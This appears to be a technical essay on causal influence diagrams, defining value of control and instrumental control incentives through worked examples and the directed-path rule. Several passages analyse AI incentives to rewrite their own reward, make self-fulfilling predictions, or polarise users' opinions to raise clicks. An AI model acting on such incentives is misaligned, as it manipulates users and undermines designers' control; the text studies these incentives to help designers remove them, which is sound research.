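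The two constructions correspond to two reasons for wanting control of a variable. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues illustrate them with a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat to become as fit as possible. The right number depends on the person's physical activity, which the system can't observe. Instead, it receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of the distance walked, which is the step count times 0.8 metres.

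Controlling physical activity would help directly, because exercise makes people fitter. Controlling the tracker's firmware would help only through better information, since a more accurate step count allows a better recommendation. Controlling the distance estimate wouldn't help, because the system already has the step count, which makes the estimate non-requisite whatever its formula.

Every variable that passes the rule offers at least one of the two kinds of benefit in some model, and a variable can offer both. But a path through the decision doesn't always indicate a benefit from better information. For example, suppose an agent sees a coin and gets a utility of 1 for matching it. The graph has the path coin → decision → utility, and the coin is requisite. But the agent already sees the coin perfectly, and the coin isn't evidence of anything else that affects utility. Everitt, Ortega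 and colleagues therefore count a path through the decision as a source of better information only if an observation on the path would stay relevant when all the arrows out of that observation are removed. The step count meets this test because it is evidence of physical activity, which affects fitness independently of the step count.

A variable can have positive value of control even if observing it would be useless. If the calorie system already observes exactly which firmware the tracker runs, information about the designer's skill doesn't help it. But a better designer would have produced a better tracker, so the designer's skill can still have positive value of control. Dirty gym clothes, in contrast, can be useful to observe but not to control. They are evidence that someone has exercised, which could help if the person doesn't wear the tracker at the gym, but dirtying the clothes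 doesn't make the person fitter. If the system did observe the clothes, they would have a path to utility through its recommendation, and the system might gain from making them a more reliable sign of exercise.

### When Jones can see the rain

Suppose Jones still reads the forecast, but now waits until he can see whether it is raining before he decides about the sprinkler. This adds the arrow R → D to the graph.

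The forecast is no longer requisite now that Jones knows R. It used to carry information along F ← R → G → U, but conditioning on R blocks that path. R also blocks F → D ← R → G → U, which is open at the collider D. The minimal reduction therefore drops the arrow F → D. This leaves the forecast with no outgoing arrows, so its value of control is zero in every model with this graph.

Calculation confirms this. Jones's expected utility is now 7.6, the same as with the clairvoyant, and it stays at 7.6 under all four mappings from weather to forecast. Rain still satisfies the rule because of the path R → G → U, and its value of control is 10 − 7.6 = 2.4.

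| | Jones sees only the forecast | Jones also sees the rain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum expected utility | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Value of control of rain | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Value of control of the wet grass | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Value of control of the forecast | 1.3 | 0 |

All three values of control fall by 1.3, because seeing the rain adds 1.3 to what Jones can achieve unaided but doesn't change what he can achieve with a wizard's help. With that help he can achieve 10 if the wizard controls the rain or the grass, and 7.6 if the wizard controls the forecast.

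The ancestor condition does not reflect the change in the forecast, because F → D → G → U is still a directed path in the full graph. Under that condition, adding an arrow can only lengthen the list of variables that might be worth controlling, but under the newer rule an extra observation can also shorten the list by making other observations redundant. Giving a system better information can therefore remove any incentive for it to control its other sources.

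### Valuing what the agent cannot cause

The rule doesn't require a path from the decision to X. Rain satisfies it in both versions of Jones's problem, although he can't change the weather. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge this, remarking that we may wish gravity were weaker without being able to do much about it.

A variable can have a positive value of control even if the agent cannot influence it in the model. Such variables are included because the model may leave out some of the agent's abilities. For example, a player of *Super Mario World* has shown that the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, and a learning agent could in principle use such a trick to rewrite its own reward. If the designers had thought the agent could not affect the reward mechanism, they would have drawn no arrow to it from the agent's moves, but it would still have a positive value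 of control because it affects the reward. The value of control therefore indicates what an agent would try to control if it found a way.

However, it includes too many variables to accurately predict what the agent will do in the model as drawn. In one of the 2019 paper's examples, a question-answering system that earns reward for correct answers may gain by making its answers come true, for instance by predicting a bankruptcy that then happens because investors believe the prediction. To prevent this, Stuart Armstrong proposed tossing a coin each time. On heads, people read the answer but the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system earns its reward by being right. After tails, the state of the world still has a positive value of control because it affects the reward, but the system can't change it with an answer that nobody reads. Designers who treated every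 positive value of control as a danger would reject this arrangement even though the system can't exploit it.

This is Carey and colleagues' main objection to intervention incentives, which in their view "overstate the incentives shaping an agent's policy". They give the example of a chess program. It would gain if its opponent resigned at once, so by this definition it has an incentive to control the resignation, even when none of its moves could cause one. They raise the same problem for the value of information, since a pilot would value knowing the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair.

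The value of control can be the same whether or not the program can influence the variable. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, there are no draws, and the program wins 60% of its games against each of two opponents. The first resigns whenever its position is hopeless, and the second always plays on to checkmate. Control of the opponent's resignation is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 against either of them, and would be worth nothing only if the program were already certain to win. Yet the program can bring about a resignation by playing well against the first opponent, but not against the second. To separate these cases, Carey and colleagues defined a new incentive that also depends on what the decision can affect, which *Agent Incentives* later named the instrumental control incentive.

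## How a decision serves utility through a variable

Carey and colleagues introduce the instrumental control incentive with a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. Her decision changes attendance, which affects the test results. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but it doesn't depend on her decision. They ask how the test results would change if her decision affected them only through attendance. A variable is no use to her as a means if the decision's effect through it would leave the results the same, either because the decision doesn't change the variable or because the change makes no difference to what she wants.

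### Changing the grass and nothing else

Suppose the forecast is dry, so Jones runs the sprinkler. We apply the definition in three steps to determine whether he has an instrumental control incentive on the wetness of the grass.

1. Let X(d) be the value that X would have had under another decision d, with every noise term unchanged. Here X is the grass and d is leaving the sprinkler off, so X(d) is 1 if it rains that day and 0 if it doesn't.
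2. Let U(X(d)) be the utility if X alone took that value, while the actual decision kept all its other effects. Jones's grass is then only as wet as the rain makes it, but he still pays 4 for the sprinkler. This is a nested counterfactual, because one hypothetical supplies the value used in another.
3. Compare the expected value of U(X(d)) with the expected utility the agent actually gets, given what it has observed.

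An agent has an instrumental control incentive on X in a given context (a combination of observed values) if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some alternative decision d such that

E[U(X(d)) | context, π*] ≠ E[U | context, π*].

Since the noise terms stay the same throughout, the rain that would have wetted the grass is that same day's rain. Jones can have four kinds of day:

| Forecast | Weather | Chance, given the forecast | Best decision | Actual utility | Utility if the grass alone were as under the other decision |
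|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | 0.82 | On | 6 | −4 |
| Dry | Rain | 0.18 | On | 6 | 6 |
| Rain | Dry | 0.33 | Off | 0 | 10 |
| Rain | Rain | 0.67 | Off | 10 | 10 |

When the forecast is dry, Jones's expected utility is 6, but it would be −2.18 if the grass alone took the value it would have with the sprinkler off. When the forecast is rain, his expected utility is 6.67, but it would be 10 if the grass alone took the value it would have with the sprinkler on. The two expected utilities differ under each forecast, so Jones has an instrumental control incentive on the grass in both cases.

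In the second context, Jones has an incentive to control the grass even though he leaves the sprinkler off. Wet grass would be worth 3.33 to him, but running the sprinkler costs 4. The definition leaves out this direct cost because it considers a change to the grass alone. Everitt and colleagues describe the test as asking whether it would matter if the agent could choose its influence on X separately from its influence on everything else. On these days it would, since Jones would choose "on" for the grass and "off" for the water bill. The incentive therefore doesn't predict that he will wet the grass, and he doesn't on the 45% of days when the forecast is rain. Whether an agent influences a variable on purpose is covered by a separate definition, that of intent.

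The condition also holds whether changing the variable would raise or lower utility. When the forecast is dry, changing the grass would lower Jones's utility by 8.18, because his sprinkler is already useful. When the forecast is rain, changing the grass would raise his utility. Carey and colleagues therefore describe an agent with the incentive as one that can benefit from controlling X or would lose utility if it lost that control.

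Rain and the forecast fail the test at the first step because Jones's decision doesn't affect them. Setting them to the values they would have under another decision therefore changes nothing, although controlling them is worth 3.7 and 1.3 respectively. A side effect fails at the second step because it doesn't affect utility. For example, the sprinkler might also make the garden path muddy, but that wouldn't change Jones's utility if he doesn't mind mud.

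A variable can also pass both of these steps and fail the third, because the third compares expected utilities. Suppose a gambler has to bet on heads or tails before someone tosses a fair coin, and writes his choice on a slip. Changing the slip alone would reverse the result of every bet, but his expected winnings would stay the same, so he has no instrumental control incentive on the slip. If he could see how the coin landed before betting, he would always win, and changing the slip would make him lose, so he would have the incentive.

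### The natural indirect effect

Statisticians already had a name for the difference between the two sides of the inequality, the natural indirect effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which first appeared in 2001, considers a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the drug's effect through aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug from every patient and giving each one as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. The natural indirect effect is the resulting change in recovery.

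An experimenter can isolate the drug's direct effect by fixing everyone's aspirin intake and then varying the drug. The same method can't isolate the indirect effect through aspirin, because the drug also acts on the disease directly and no variable lies along that arrow for the experimenter to fix. Pearl therefore needed a nested counterfactual to define the indirect effect.

For a change from decision a to decision d, the natural indirect effect on an outcome Y through X is

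E[Y(a, X(d))] − E[Y(a)],

where Y(a, X(d)) is the outcome under decision a when X takes the value it would have had under d. If a is what an optimal policy chooses and Y is utility, this is the left side of the incentive's inequality minus the right side. So an agent has an instrumental control incentive on X when, under every optimal policy, some change of decision has a non-zero natural indirect effect on utility through X.

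On days with a forecast of rain, the indirect effect of switching the sprinkler on is +3.33 and the direct effect is −4. They add up to the total effect, −0.67, because Jones's utility is the sum of a term for the grass and a term for the sprinkler. In general the two effects needn't add up. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing. Then treatment cures him, but starting from no treatment, both natural effects are zero, because neither treatment without aspirin nor aspirin without treatment would cure him. Starting from treatment, the indirect effect is the whole cure, because taking away the aspirin undoes it.

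The incentive therefore depends on the starting decision, which is always an optimal one. Suppose a doctor values this patient's recovery at 1. If treatment costs 0.5, the doctor treats him and has an instrumental control incentive on the aspirin. If treatment costs 2, the doctor doesn't treat him and has no such incentive, since aspirin alone would achieve nothing. Jones has the incentive even when he leaves the sprinkler off, because he values wet grass however it got wet.

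Pearl also applies these effects to a firm that wants to know what it would gain by bluffing a competitor into believing it has made some decision. The competitor would react as if the firm had made the decision, while everything else stayed the same. If the best available bluff would change the firm's expected profit, the firm has an instrumental control incentive on what the competitor believes.

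### Three versions of the definition

Carey and colleagues called an instrumental control incentive a "control incentive". Their 2020 version requires that, for every optimal policy, there is some context with positive probability, and some alternative decision in that context, for which the two expected utilities differ. Everitt and colleagues fixed the context first, then required the expected utilities to differ for every optimal policy. They added the word "instrumental" because the agent controls X as a means of gaining utility.

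Fixing the context first shows which observations give rise to the incentive, but it doesn't change whether the agent has the incentive in at least one context. Jones's choice after one forecast doesn't affect his utility after the other. So if he had an optimal choice for each forecast under which changing the grass made no difference, he could combine those choices into one optimal policy, and that policy would also fail the 2020 condition.

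The 2021 definition doesn't specify whether the inequality must hold for some d or for every d. It can't be every d, because d could be the agent's actual decision, and then X would be set to the value it already has, which changes nothing. Carey's thesis calls d "an alternative decision", which fits the explicit wording of the 2020 definition.

The alternative decision d may also have to differ between optimal policies. Suppose a host can hold a party in the garden or the hall, and both are equally good as long as the guests go to the right place. The invitation names the place she has chosen. If she chooses the garden, the alternative that matters is "hall", because an invitation to the hall would send the guests to the wrong place. The reverse holds if she chooses the hall. No single d works for both policies, but the invitation is useful under either. The 2020 wording gives the right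 answer here because it lets d depend on the policy.

Carey's thesis also extends the definition from one variable to a set of variables. All the variables in the set take the values they would have had under d, and everything else stays as it was.

### Two means to one end

Sets of variables matter when an agent has more than one good way to reach its goal. Suppose an agent chooses x, y or neither. X is 1 if it chooses x, Y is 1 if it chooses y, and its utility is 1 if either variable is 1. Always choosing x and always choosing y are both optimal. The table shows the agent's utility when variables take the values they would have had under "neither".

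| Policy | Actual utility | X alone changed | Y alone changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent has no instrumental control incentive on Y, because under the policy "always x" its utility is 1 whatever happens to Y. It has none on X either, by the same argument with the policy "always y". But it does have one on the pair, because changing both variables reduces its utility to 0 under either policy and under any random mixture of the two.

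The definition requires the inequality under every optimal policy, so its conclusion holds whichever one the agent follows. If it required the inequality under only some optimal policy, X and Y would each count separately, but we could no longer infer anything from the incentive about an agent following the other policy. The drawback of the stricter requirement is that checking variables one at a time can miss something important. If X and Y were two ways of misleading a user, a designer who checked each of them alone would find no incentive, although every optimal policy misleads the user.

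Checking the largest possible set doesn't solve the problem, because effects can cancel. Suppose the sprinkler costs 10/3 to run, and the graph includes the water bill as a separate variable between the sprinkler and utility. When the forecast is rain, Jones's expected utility is 6.67 whether he runs the sprinkler or not. He still has an instrumental control incentive on the grass, because changing the grass alone would raise his expected utility to 10 if the sprinkler is off and lower it to 3.33 if it is on. But he has no such incentive on the grass and the bill together. All the effects of his decision pass through those two variables, so changing both has the same effect on his utility as changing the decision, and his expected utility stays at 6.67. An agent has the incentive on a set that carries all of the decision's effects only when some available decision is worse than the best one.

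### Two worlds at once

U(X(d)) combines the value that X would have had under one decision with the other consequences of a different decision, but Jones can't both run the sprinkler and leave it off on the same morning. Carey calls such quantities cross-world. The same problem arises with Pearl's patients. The only sure way to find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take if treated is to treat that patient, who is then no longer untreated. Randomly assigning patients to two groups doesn't help, because each patient still ends up in only one.

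A direct test would require a trial in which researchers observe a person under one treatment, restore every condition to what it was before, and then observe the same person under the other treatment. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland pointed this out in 1992, according to Andrews and Didelez (2020) in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*. Such a trial is rarely possible with people, but a researcher can run one in a computer simulation by restarting it from the same state with the same random numbers.

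Without such a trial, researchers need an assumption about how the two worlds are related. The usual one is cross-world independence. It says that the value X would have under decision d is independent of the outcome that would follow if the decision were a and X were held at any given value. With this assumption, and no other confounding,

E[U(X(d))] = Σ E[U | decision a, X = x] × P(X = x | decision d),

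where the sum runs over the possible values x of X. Ordinary experiments can measure every term on the right. The assumption holds for Jones's grass, because once the grass and the sprinkler are fixed, his utility doesn't depend on anything else. On days with a dry forecast, the formula gives −4 × 0.82 + 6 × 0.18 ≈ −2.18, the same figure as before.

The assumption can fail even in a model whose noise terms are all independent. Suppose a gardener chooses between fertilisers A and B. Each turns half of her hydrangeas blue and the other half pink. A machine reads the colour of each plant and prints a label. For each plant, she earns 1 if the label matches the colour, plus 1 if she used A, which is cheaper. She should use A, which earns her 2 per plant.

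Whether her choice of fertiliser earns money through the label depends on what colour each plant would have turned with the other fertiliser. In one model, the fertiliser makes no difference to a plant's colour. The label would be the same under B as under A, so switching only the label to its value under B changes nothing, and she has no instrumental control incentive on it. In another model, every plant that turns blue with A would have turned pink with B, and vice versa. Switching the label while keeping the fertiliser the same would make every label wrong and cut her earnings to 1, so she does have the incentive. As with the two models of a watered lawn, experiments that give each plant only one fertiliser can't distinguish these models, so even unlimited data from such experiments can't show whether she has the incentive.

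The problem is the flower's colour, which can depend on the fertiliser and affects both the label and her earnings. Andrews and Didelez explain that such an intermediate variable generally breaks cross-world independence, whether or not researchers measure it. They also show that cross-world independence can fail even without one. Their example is knee replacement surgery, which may improve quality of life partly by making people walk faster. They imagine a gene that slows people's walking only if they don't have the surgery and causes scarring only if they do. Among people who have had the surgery, the gene affects quality of life but not walking speed. Among the others, it affects quality of life only through walking speed. So there is no confounding between walking speed and quality of life in either group. But how fast someone would have walked without surgery is still related to their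 quality of life after it, because both depend on the gene.

A structural causal influence model rules out this second problem by requiring a node for every common cause, so the gene would have to appear in the graph. But the modeller can include the gene only if they know about it. Researchers disagree about whether to make assumptions this strong. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, contrast Pearl's models, which assume independent noise terms and so can imply independence across worlds, with Robins's models, which impose independence only within the world of a single intervention. The instrumental control incentive belongs to Pearl's tradition.

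Nabi and Benkeser review several ways to avoid the assumption, one of which is to calculate bounds. In the hydrangea example, the experiments show only that the gardener would earn between 1 and 2 per plant if the label alone were what it would be under B. This range includes the 2 she actually earns, so the bounds don't settle whether she has the incentive.

Another option is to replace the value X would have had for that particular plant with a random draw from the values X takes under d. A randomly drawn label matches half the time, so she would earn 1.5 in either model. Researchers can estimate this "interventional" effect without assuming cross-world independence, but it measures something different. It implies a loss of 0.5 even in the model where the fertiliser never changes a label.

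Experiments can also measure some counterfactual quantities. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, build on a 2015 procedure that lets an agent sample directly from a counterfactual distribution, and investigate which other quantities physical experiments can measure. A simple way to make an indirect effect testable is to split the decision into parts that an experimenter can vary separately, which Nabi and Benkeser discuss as separable effects. Jones's sprinkler has two such parts, the water that reaches the lawn and the water he pays for. On mornings with a dry forecast, he could run the water into a drain. He would still pay 4, but the grass would be only as wet as the rain made it. If the diverted water affected nothing else he cared about, his average utility on those days would approach −2.18.

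## The directed-path rule and its proof

To test the definition directly, we need a complete model, all of its optimal policies, and a counterfactual comparison that experiments often can't make. But we can sometimes rule out the incentive from the graph's arrows alone. Carey and colleagues proved the following rule in 2020, and Everitt and colleagues restated it in 2021 under the incentive's current name.

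A graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

In Jones's graph, the wet grass satisfies the rule because of the path D → G → U. Rain fails because no directed path leads from the decision to it. X can also be at either end of the path, so a utility node passes if the decision can affect it, and the decision passes if it can affect any utility node. When X is the decision, the nested counterfactual is the utility Jones would have had if he had decided differently.

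### Two searches through the graph

We can use two searches to find every variable that satisfies the rule. One follows arrows forwards from the decision, and the other follows them backwards from the utility nodes. A variable X satisfies the rule if both searches reach it, because the path from the decision to X and the path from X to utility then join into one. Each search crosses an arrow at most once, so the total time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows. Checking the definition in a model can take far longer, since an agent with 20 yes-or-no observations may face more than a million contexts.

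Unlike the rule for value of control, this rule doesn't need the minimal reduction. The graph has no cycles, so a path that starts at the decision never returns to it and never uses an arrow into it. The agent's observations therefore don't affect which variables pass. When Jones could see the rain, the forecast lost its value of control, but the same variables pass the directed-path rule whether or not he sees it. No observation can pass, since the decision can't affect something the agent has already seen.

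Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021) present PyCID, a Python library that applies both rules. The user lists the graph's arrows and marks the decision and utility nodes. `admits_ici_list` then returns the variables that pass the directed-path rule, and `admits_voc_list` returns those that can have a positive value of control. The 2021 version could not determine whether a particular model has an instrumental control incentive, because it stored conditional probabilities rather than the functions that nested counterfactuals require. Version 0.8.2 still checks incentives only in graphs with one decision.

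### A recommender and a grade predictor

One of the library's examples is the recommender system from *Agent Incentives*. An algorithm chooses posts (P) to show a user, and its utility is the user's clicks (C). It can't see the user's original opinions (O), so it relies on an approximate model of them (M). The posts may influence the opinions the user ends up with (I). The graph's arrows are O → M, O → I, M → P, P → I, I → C and P → C.

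The posts have directed paths to the influenced opinions and the clicks, and every other variable in the graph has a directed path to the clicks. So the posts, the influenced opinions and the clicks satisfy the rule, while the original opinions and the model of them do not. The library returns the same list. It also lists the original opinions, the model, the influenced opinions and the clicks as variables that can all have a positive value of control. The algorithm could gain from a more accurate model of the user, or from a user who had started out with different opinions, but its choice of posts does not change the model or the original opinions.

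Because of the path P → I → C, the graph doesn't rule out that the algorithm could get more clicks by changing the user's opinions. For example, Carey suggests that if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict, the algorithm may do better by showing posts that provoke strong emotions. Designers can remove the path by rewarding the algorithm for something other than actual clicks.

In a second example from Fox and colleagues, a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades from information such as which school they attended, and the system's utility is the accuracy of its predictions. The only arrow out of the prediction leads to accuracy, so only the prediction and its accuracy pass the rule's test. The grade affects accuracy but fails because the prediction doesn't change it. If lecturers saw the predictions and gave more help to the students with the highest ones, the graph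 would need an arrow from prediction to grade, and the grade would pass. The system might then increase its accuracy by making predictions that bring about the predicted grades.

### Why a variable that fails has no incentive

Suppose no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Then either the decision has no directed path to X, or X has no directed path to a utility node, since otherwise the two paths would join to form a path through X. Take any model with this graph, any policy and any alternative decision d.

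1. If the decision can't reach X, then X(d) = X. The value of X depends only on its own noise term and its ancestors, and the decision is not one of them. Setting X to a value it already has changes nothing, so U(X(d)) = U.
2. If X can't reach utility, X(d) may differ from X. But no utility node depends on X, either directly or through other variables, so again U(X(d)) = U.

The two utilities are equal for every value of the noise terms, so their expected values are equal in every context and the inequality in the definition never holds.

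Jones's newspaper falls under the first case, because his decision has no effect on whether it arrives. The muddy garden path falls under the second case if he doesn't mind mud.

Unlike the corresponding proof for value of control, this proof doesn't require an optimal policy. Whatever policy the agent follows, its decision can't affect utility through a variable that fails the directed-path rule.

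Carey also proves the rule for sets of variables. A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on a set exactly when at least one member of the set is on a directed path from the decision to utility. It isn't enough for the decision to affect one member and for another member to affect utility. For example, the sprinkler muddies the garden path and the rain affects Jones's utility, but the graph admits no such incentive on the set of mud and rain. A different decision would change the mud but not the rain, and the mud makes no difference to Jones.

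Checking a model's variables one at a time can miss an incentive to control two of them together, as it did for the agent with two equally good means to its goal. In the graph, each of those means satisfies the directed-path rule on its own, so a designer who uses the rule doesn't need to check every combination of variables.

### Why a variable that passes can have the incentive

For completeness, we need at least one model with the incentive for every graph in which X passes. Everitt and colleagues use a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it. Write the path as

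D → Z₁ → Z₂ → … → U,

where X is one of the variables on it. The agent chooses D = 0 or D = 1. Every later variable on the path takes the value of its predecessor, and every variable off the path is always 0, including any other utility nodes. Some variables on the path may have additional parents, but their functions ignore them.

The decision's value is copied along the path to U, so U = D. The observations are all off the path, so they are always 0 and the agent faces only one context. Its only optimal choice there is D = 1, which gives a utility of 1.

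Now let d = 0 be the alternative decision. X would have been 0 under it, so X(0) = 0. If we set X alone to 0, the later variables copy the 0 and utility falls to 0. Hence

E[U(X(0))] = 0 ≠ 1 = E[U],

and the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

In the recommender graph, we can use the path P → I → C. Let the posts be calm (0) or polarising (1). The user's opinions match the posts, and the user clicks exactly when those opinions are polarised. The arrow P → C is still in the graph, but in this model the clicks don't respond to the posts directly. The algorithm always shows polarising posts and always gets a click. If the posts stayed polarising but the user's opinions were what they would have been after calm posts, the algorithm would get no clicks.

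An instrumental control incentive requires only that an effect travels forwards from the decision. Copying is enough to carry that effect, so the copying model doesn't need the hidden coins and broken sensors used for value of control. Because a copying model exists for every path, no sound rule based on the graph alone could rule out more variables than the directed-path rule.

### Comparing the rules on a graph

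The table applies both rules to Jones's original problem, with the newspaper, the neighbour's umbrella and the muddy path added.

| Variable | Can the decision reach it? | Can it reach utility? | Can have positive value of control | Admits an instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forecast | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Newspaper | No | Only through a non-requisite observation | No | No |
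| Neighbour's umbrella | No | No | No | No |
| Sprinkler decision | Yes | Yes | Not defined | Yes |
| Wet grass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Muddy path | Yes | No | No | No |
| Utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Carey and colleagues find the same pattern in an extended version of their lecture example. Attendance and test results pass the directed-path rule, while illness and the number of graduate students in the class fail it but can have a positive value of control. The reviews of the lecturer's latest paper, which she has also read, fail both rules, as Jones's newspaper does, because they contain nothing useful about the lecture.

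Everitt, Fox and colleagues call the instrumental control incentive "a refinement of value of control" to variables that the agent is able and willing to control. They don't prove this, but for graphs it follows from the two rules, because every variable that passes the directed-path rule also passes the rule for value of control. The only exception is the decision, for which value of control is undefined.

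Suppose X is on a directed path from the decision to utility. The part of the path from X to utility contains no arrow into the decision, because such an arrow would complete a cycle. The minimal reduction is missing only arrows into the decision, so it still contains this directed path from X to utility, which is the condition for value of control.

The converse holds if there is a directed path from the decision to X. If X has a directed path to utility in the minimal reduction, it has the same path in the full graph, and we can join the two to get a directed path from the decision through X to utility. So a variable other than the decision passes the directed-path rule exactly when it passes the rule for value of control and there is a directed path to it from the decision.

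### Comparing the incentives in a model

In a particular model, however, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable whose value of control is zero. In the copying model, for example, the agent has this incentive on every variable along the path, but it already gets the maximum utility of 1, so the value of control is zero for every variable.

The same thing happens to Jones if his sprinkler is free to run, since control of the grass is then worth nothing to him. But on days with a dry forecast, his expected utility would still fall from 10 to 1.82 if the grass alone were as it would be with the sprinkler off, the same drop of 8.18 as when the sprinkler cost 4. The cost of running the sprinkler affects how much a wizard could save him, but not how much he relies on the sprinkler to wet the grass.

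A variable can also have positive value of control without an instrumental control incentive, even if it passes both rules. Suppose the sprinkler's pipe has come loose, so that running the sprinkler still costs 4 but doesn't wet the grass. Jones never runs it, and his expected utility is 4. A wizard who kept the grass wet would raise this to 10. But Jones's decision no longer affects the grass, so he has no instrumental control incentive on it.

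With a version in which Jones doesn't care about the grass, all four combinations occur in models with the same arrows:

| Version of the problem | Value of control of the grass | Instrumental control incentive on the grass |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler works and costs 4 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Sprinkler works and is free | 0 | Yes |
| Pipe is loose and sprinkler costs 4 | 6 | No |
| Jones cares only about the cost of 4 | 0 | No |

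The two quantities can differ in this way because value of control compares what the agent has with the best it could have, while the instrumental control incentive depends on what would happen if its influence on the variable were different. An agent that already controls a variable as well as it could wish gains nothing from more control, but may lose a lot if its influence is removed. In the copying version of the recommender, the algorithm gets all its clicks by changing the user's opinions, but a designer who calculated only values of control would find that the value for the influenced opinions is zero, because the algorithm's posts already polarise them completely.

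## What a path in the graph does and does not show

If no directed path runs from the decision through X to utility, no model with that graph has an instrumental control incentive on X. If there is such a path, at least one model with that graph has the incentive, but it may not be the model we care about. For example, when the pipe of Jones's sprinkler came loose, the incentive disappeared even though the path D → G → U stayed in the graph.

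The two verdicts differ in strength because an arrow from X to Y allows Y's function to use X but doesn't require it to, whereas a missing arrow forbids it. According to *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), the assumptions in a causal diagram lie in its missing edges. A graph with every possible arrow therefore encodes very few assumptions, and the directed-path rule then excludes an instrumental control incentive only for variables that come before the decision.

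This is easy to overlook when stating results. *MONA* (2025) compares two ways of training an agent that takes a series of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise the sum of all its rewards, while MONA trains each action to maximise only the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of that action. A theorem in the paper states that the ordinary agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while the MONA agent has none beyond the immediate step. The proof relies on the directed-path rule, so the claim about the MONA agent holds in every model with the graph. But for the ordinary agent, the proof shows only that the graph admits the incentives. For example, if all the later rewards were constant, the ordinary agent would have no control incentive on the later states.

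### Effects that cancel

A path can carry real effects without creating an incentive. Suppose a woman wants her room warm and decides whether to open the window (D = 1) or keep it shut (D = 0). The window's state is X = D. Opening the window lets out heat B = X, but a thermostat then turns up the heating, which adds heat A = X. Her utility is the net gain in warmth, U = A − B, which is 0 whichever she chooses. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, give a thermostat like this as a realistic example of cancelling paths.

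Two directed paths run through the window, D → X → A → U and D → X → B → U, but U = X − X = 0 whatever she does. If her decision stayed the same but the window were in the state her other decision would have produced, the heating and the heat loss would both change and U would still be 0, so she has no instrumental control incentive on the window.

She does have an instrumental control incentive on the heating. With the window shut, her utility would be 1 instead of 0 if the heating alone ran as it would with the window open. With the window open, her utility would be −1 if the heating alone ran as it would with the window shut. So an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on one variable on a path but not on the variable just before it.

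Effects can also cancel on average, as they did for the gambler's betting slip. Suppose an agent chooses D = −1 or D = 1, X copies D, and U = X × S, where S is a fair coin with values −1 and 1 that the agent can't see. Expected utility is 0 whatever the value of X, so there is no incentive to control X. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013), which first appeared in 1995, uses a similar bet to distinguish responsiveness from probabilistic dependence. Winning is responsive to the bet, because a different bet would have changed the result however the coin landed, but it is probabilistically independent of the bet, because the chance of winning is always 1/2.

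Both examples depend on an exact balance. If the heating replaces only 90% of the lost heat, U = 0.9X − X = −0.1X. The woman keeps the window shut, and she has an incentive on it because opening it alone would lower her utility by 0.1. If the coin lands on 1 with probability 0.51, the agent chooses X = 1 and gets an expected utility of 0.02. Changing X alone would reduce this to −0.02.

### How often a path brings an incentive

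These examples suggest that a path without an incentive is a rare coincidence. Carey leaves open how often a path comes with an incentive, but he suggests that a proof might resemble a known one about d-separation. In *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, first published in 1995, Meek (2013) fixed a graph in which every variable has finitely many values and treated the conditional probabilities as numbers to choose. If the graph does not d-separate two variables, they can be independent only when these numbers satisfy a certain polynomial equation, which some choices of the numbers violate. The solutions to such an equation have zero volume, just as a curve has zero area. A graph has only finitely many possible independences, so all the exceptions together also have zero volume, and conditional probabilities drawn at random from a smooth distribution have zero probability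 of being an exception.

Boeken and colleagues prove a related result that also covers variables with infinitely many values. They show that an arbitrarily small change to a model can remove every exact cancellation of effects, and that if a model has no exact cancellations, a small enough change won't create one.

Neither theorem applies directly to control incentives. Utility can depend on X without its expected value depending on X, for instance if X affects only how much utility varies. The incentive also involves a nested counterfactual, which conditional probabilities don't determine, as the hydrangea example showed. And it has to be present under every optimal policy, but which policies are optimal depends on the probabilities.

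For models with finitely many values, however, we can adapt Meek's method by using the mapping variables introduced earlier.

1. Treat the probabilities of the possible mappings as the numbers to choose. Unlike conditional probabilities, they determine every nested counterfactual.
2. Fix a context, a decision and an alternative decision. Take the change in expected utility from setting X alone to its value under the alternative, and multiply it by the probability of the context. The result is a polynomial in the chosen numbers.
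3. If a directed path runs from the decision through X to utility, a version of the copying model makes this polynomial non-zero. The polynomial is therefore zero only on a set of zero volume.
4. By the same argument, two decisions have equal expected utility in some context only on a set of zero volume. In almost all models, then, the agent has a single best decision in each context and an instrumental control incentive on X in all of them.

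If someone drew the mapping probabilities from a smooth distribution, a path would bring an incentive with probability one, but real systems don't arise that way. In Jones's problem, rain always wets the grass, whereas a randomly drawn model would give the grass some chance of staying dry, so his ordinary problem belongs to a set of zero volume. Engineers also create cancellations on purpose. A thermostat, for example, is designed to offset the effect of things like open windows.

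An incentive can also be present but too small to matter. Meek raises a similar concern about learning graphs from data. He expects the interesting difficulties to come from near violations of his condition rather than exact ones.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, an observer could reconstruct the causal graph of everything upstream of utility from the optimal policies for a large enough set of changes to the environment. The theorem covers "almost all" causal influence diagrams, but it doesn't establish how often a path brings a control incentive.

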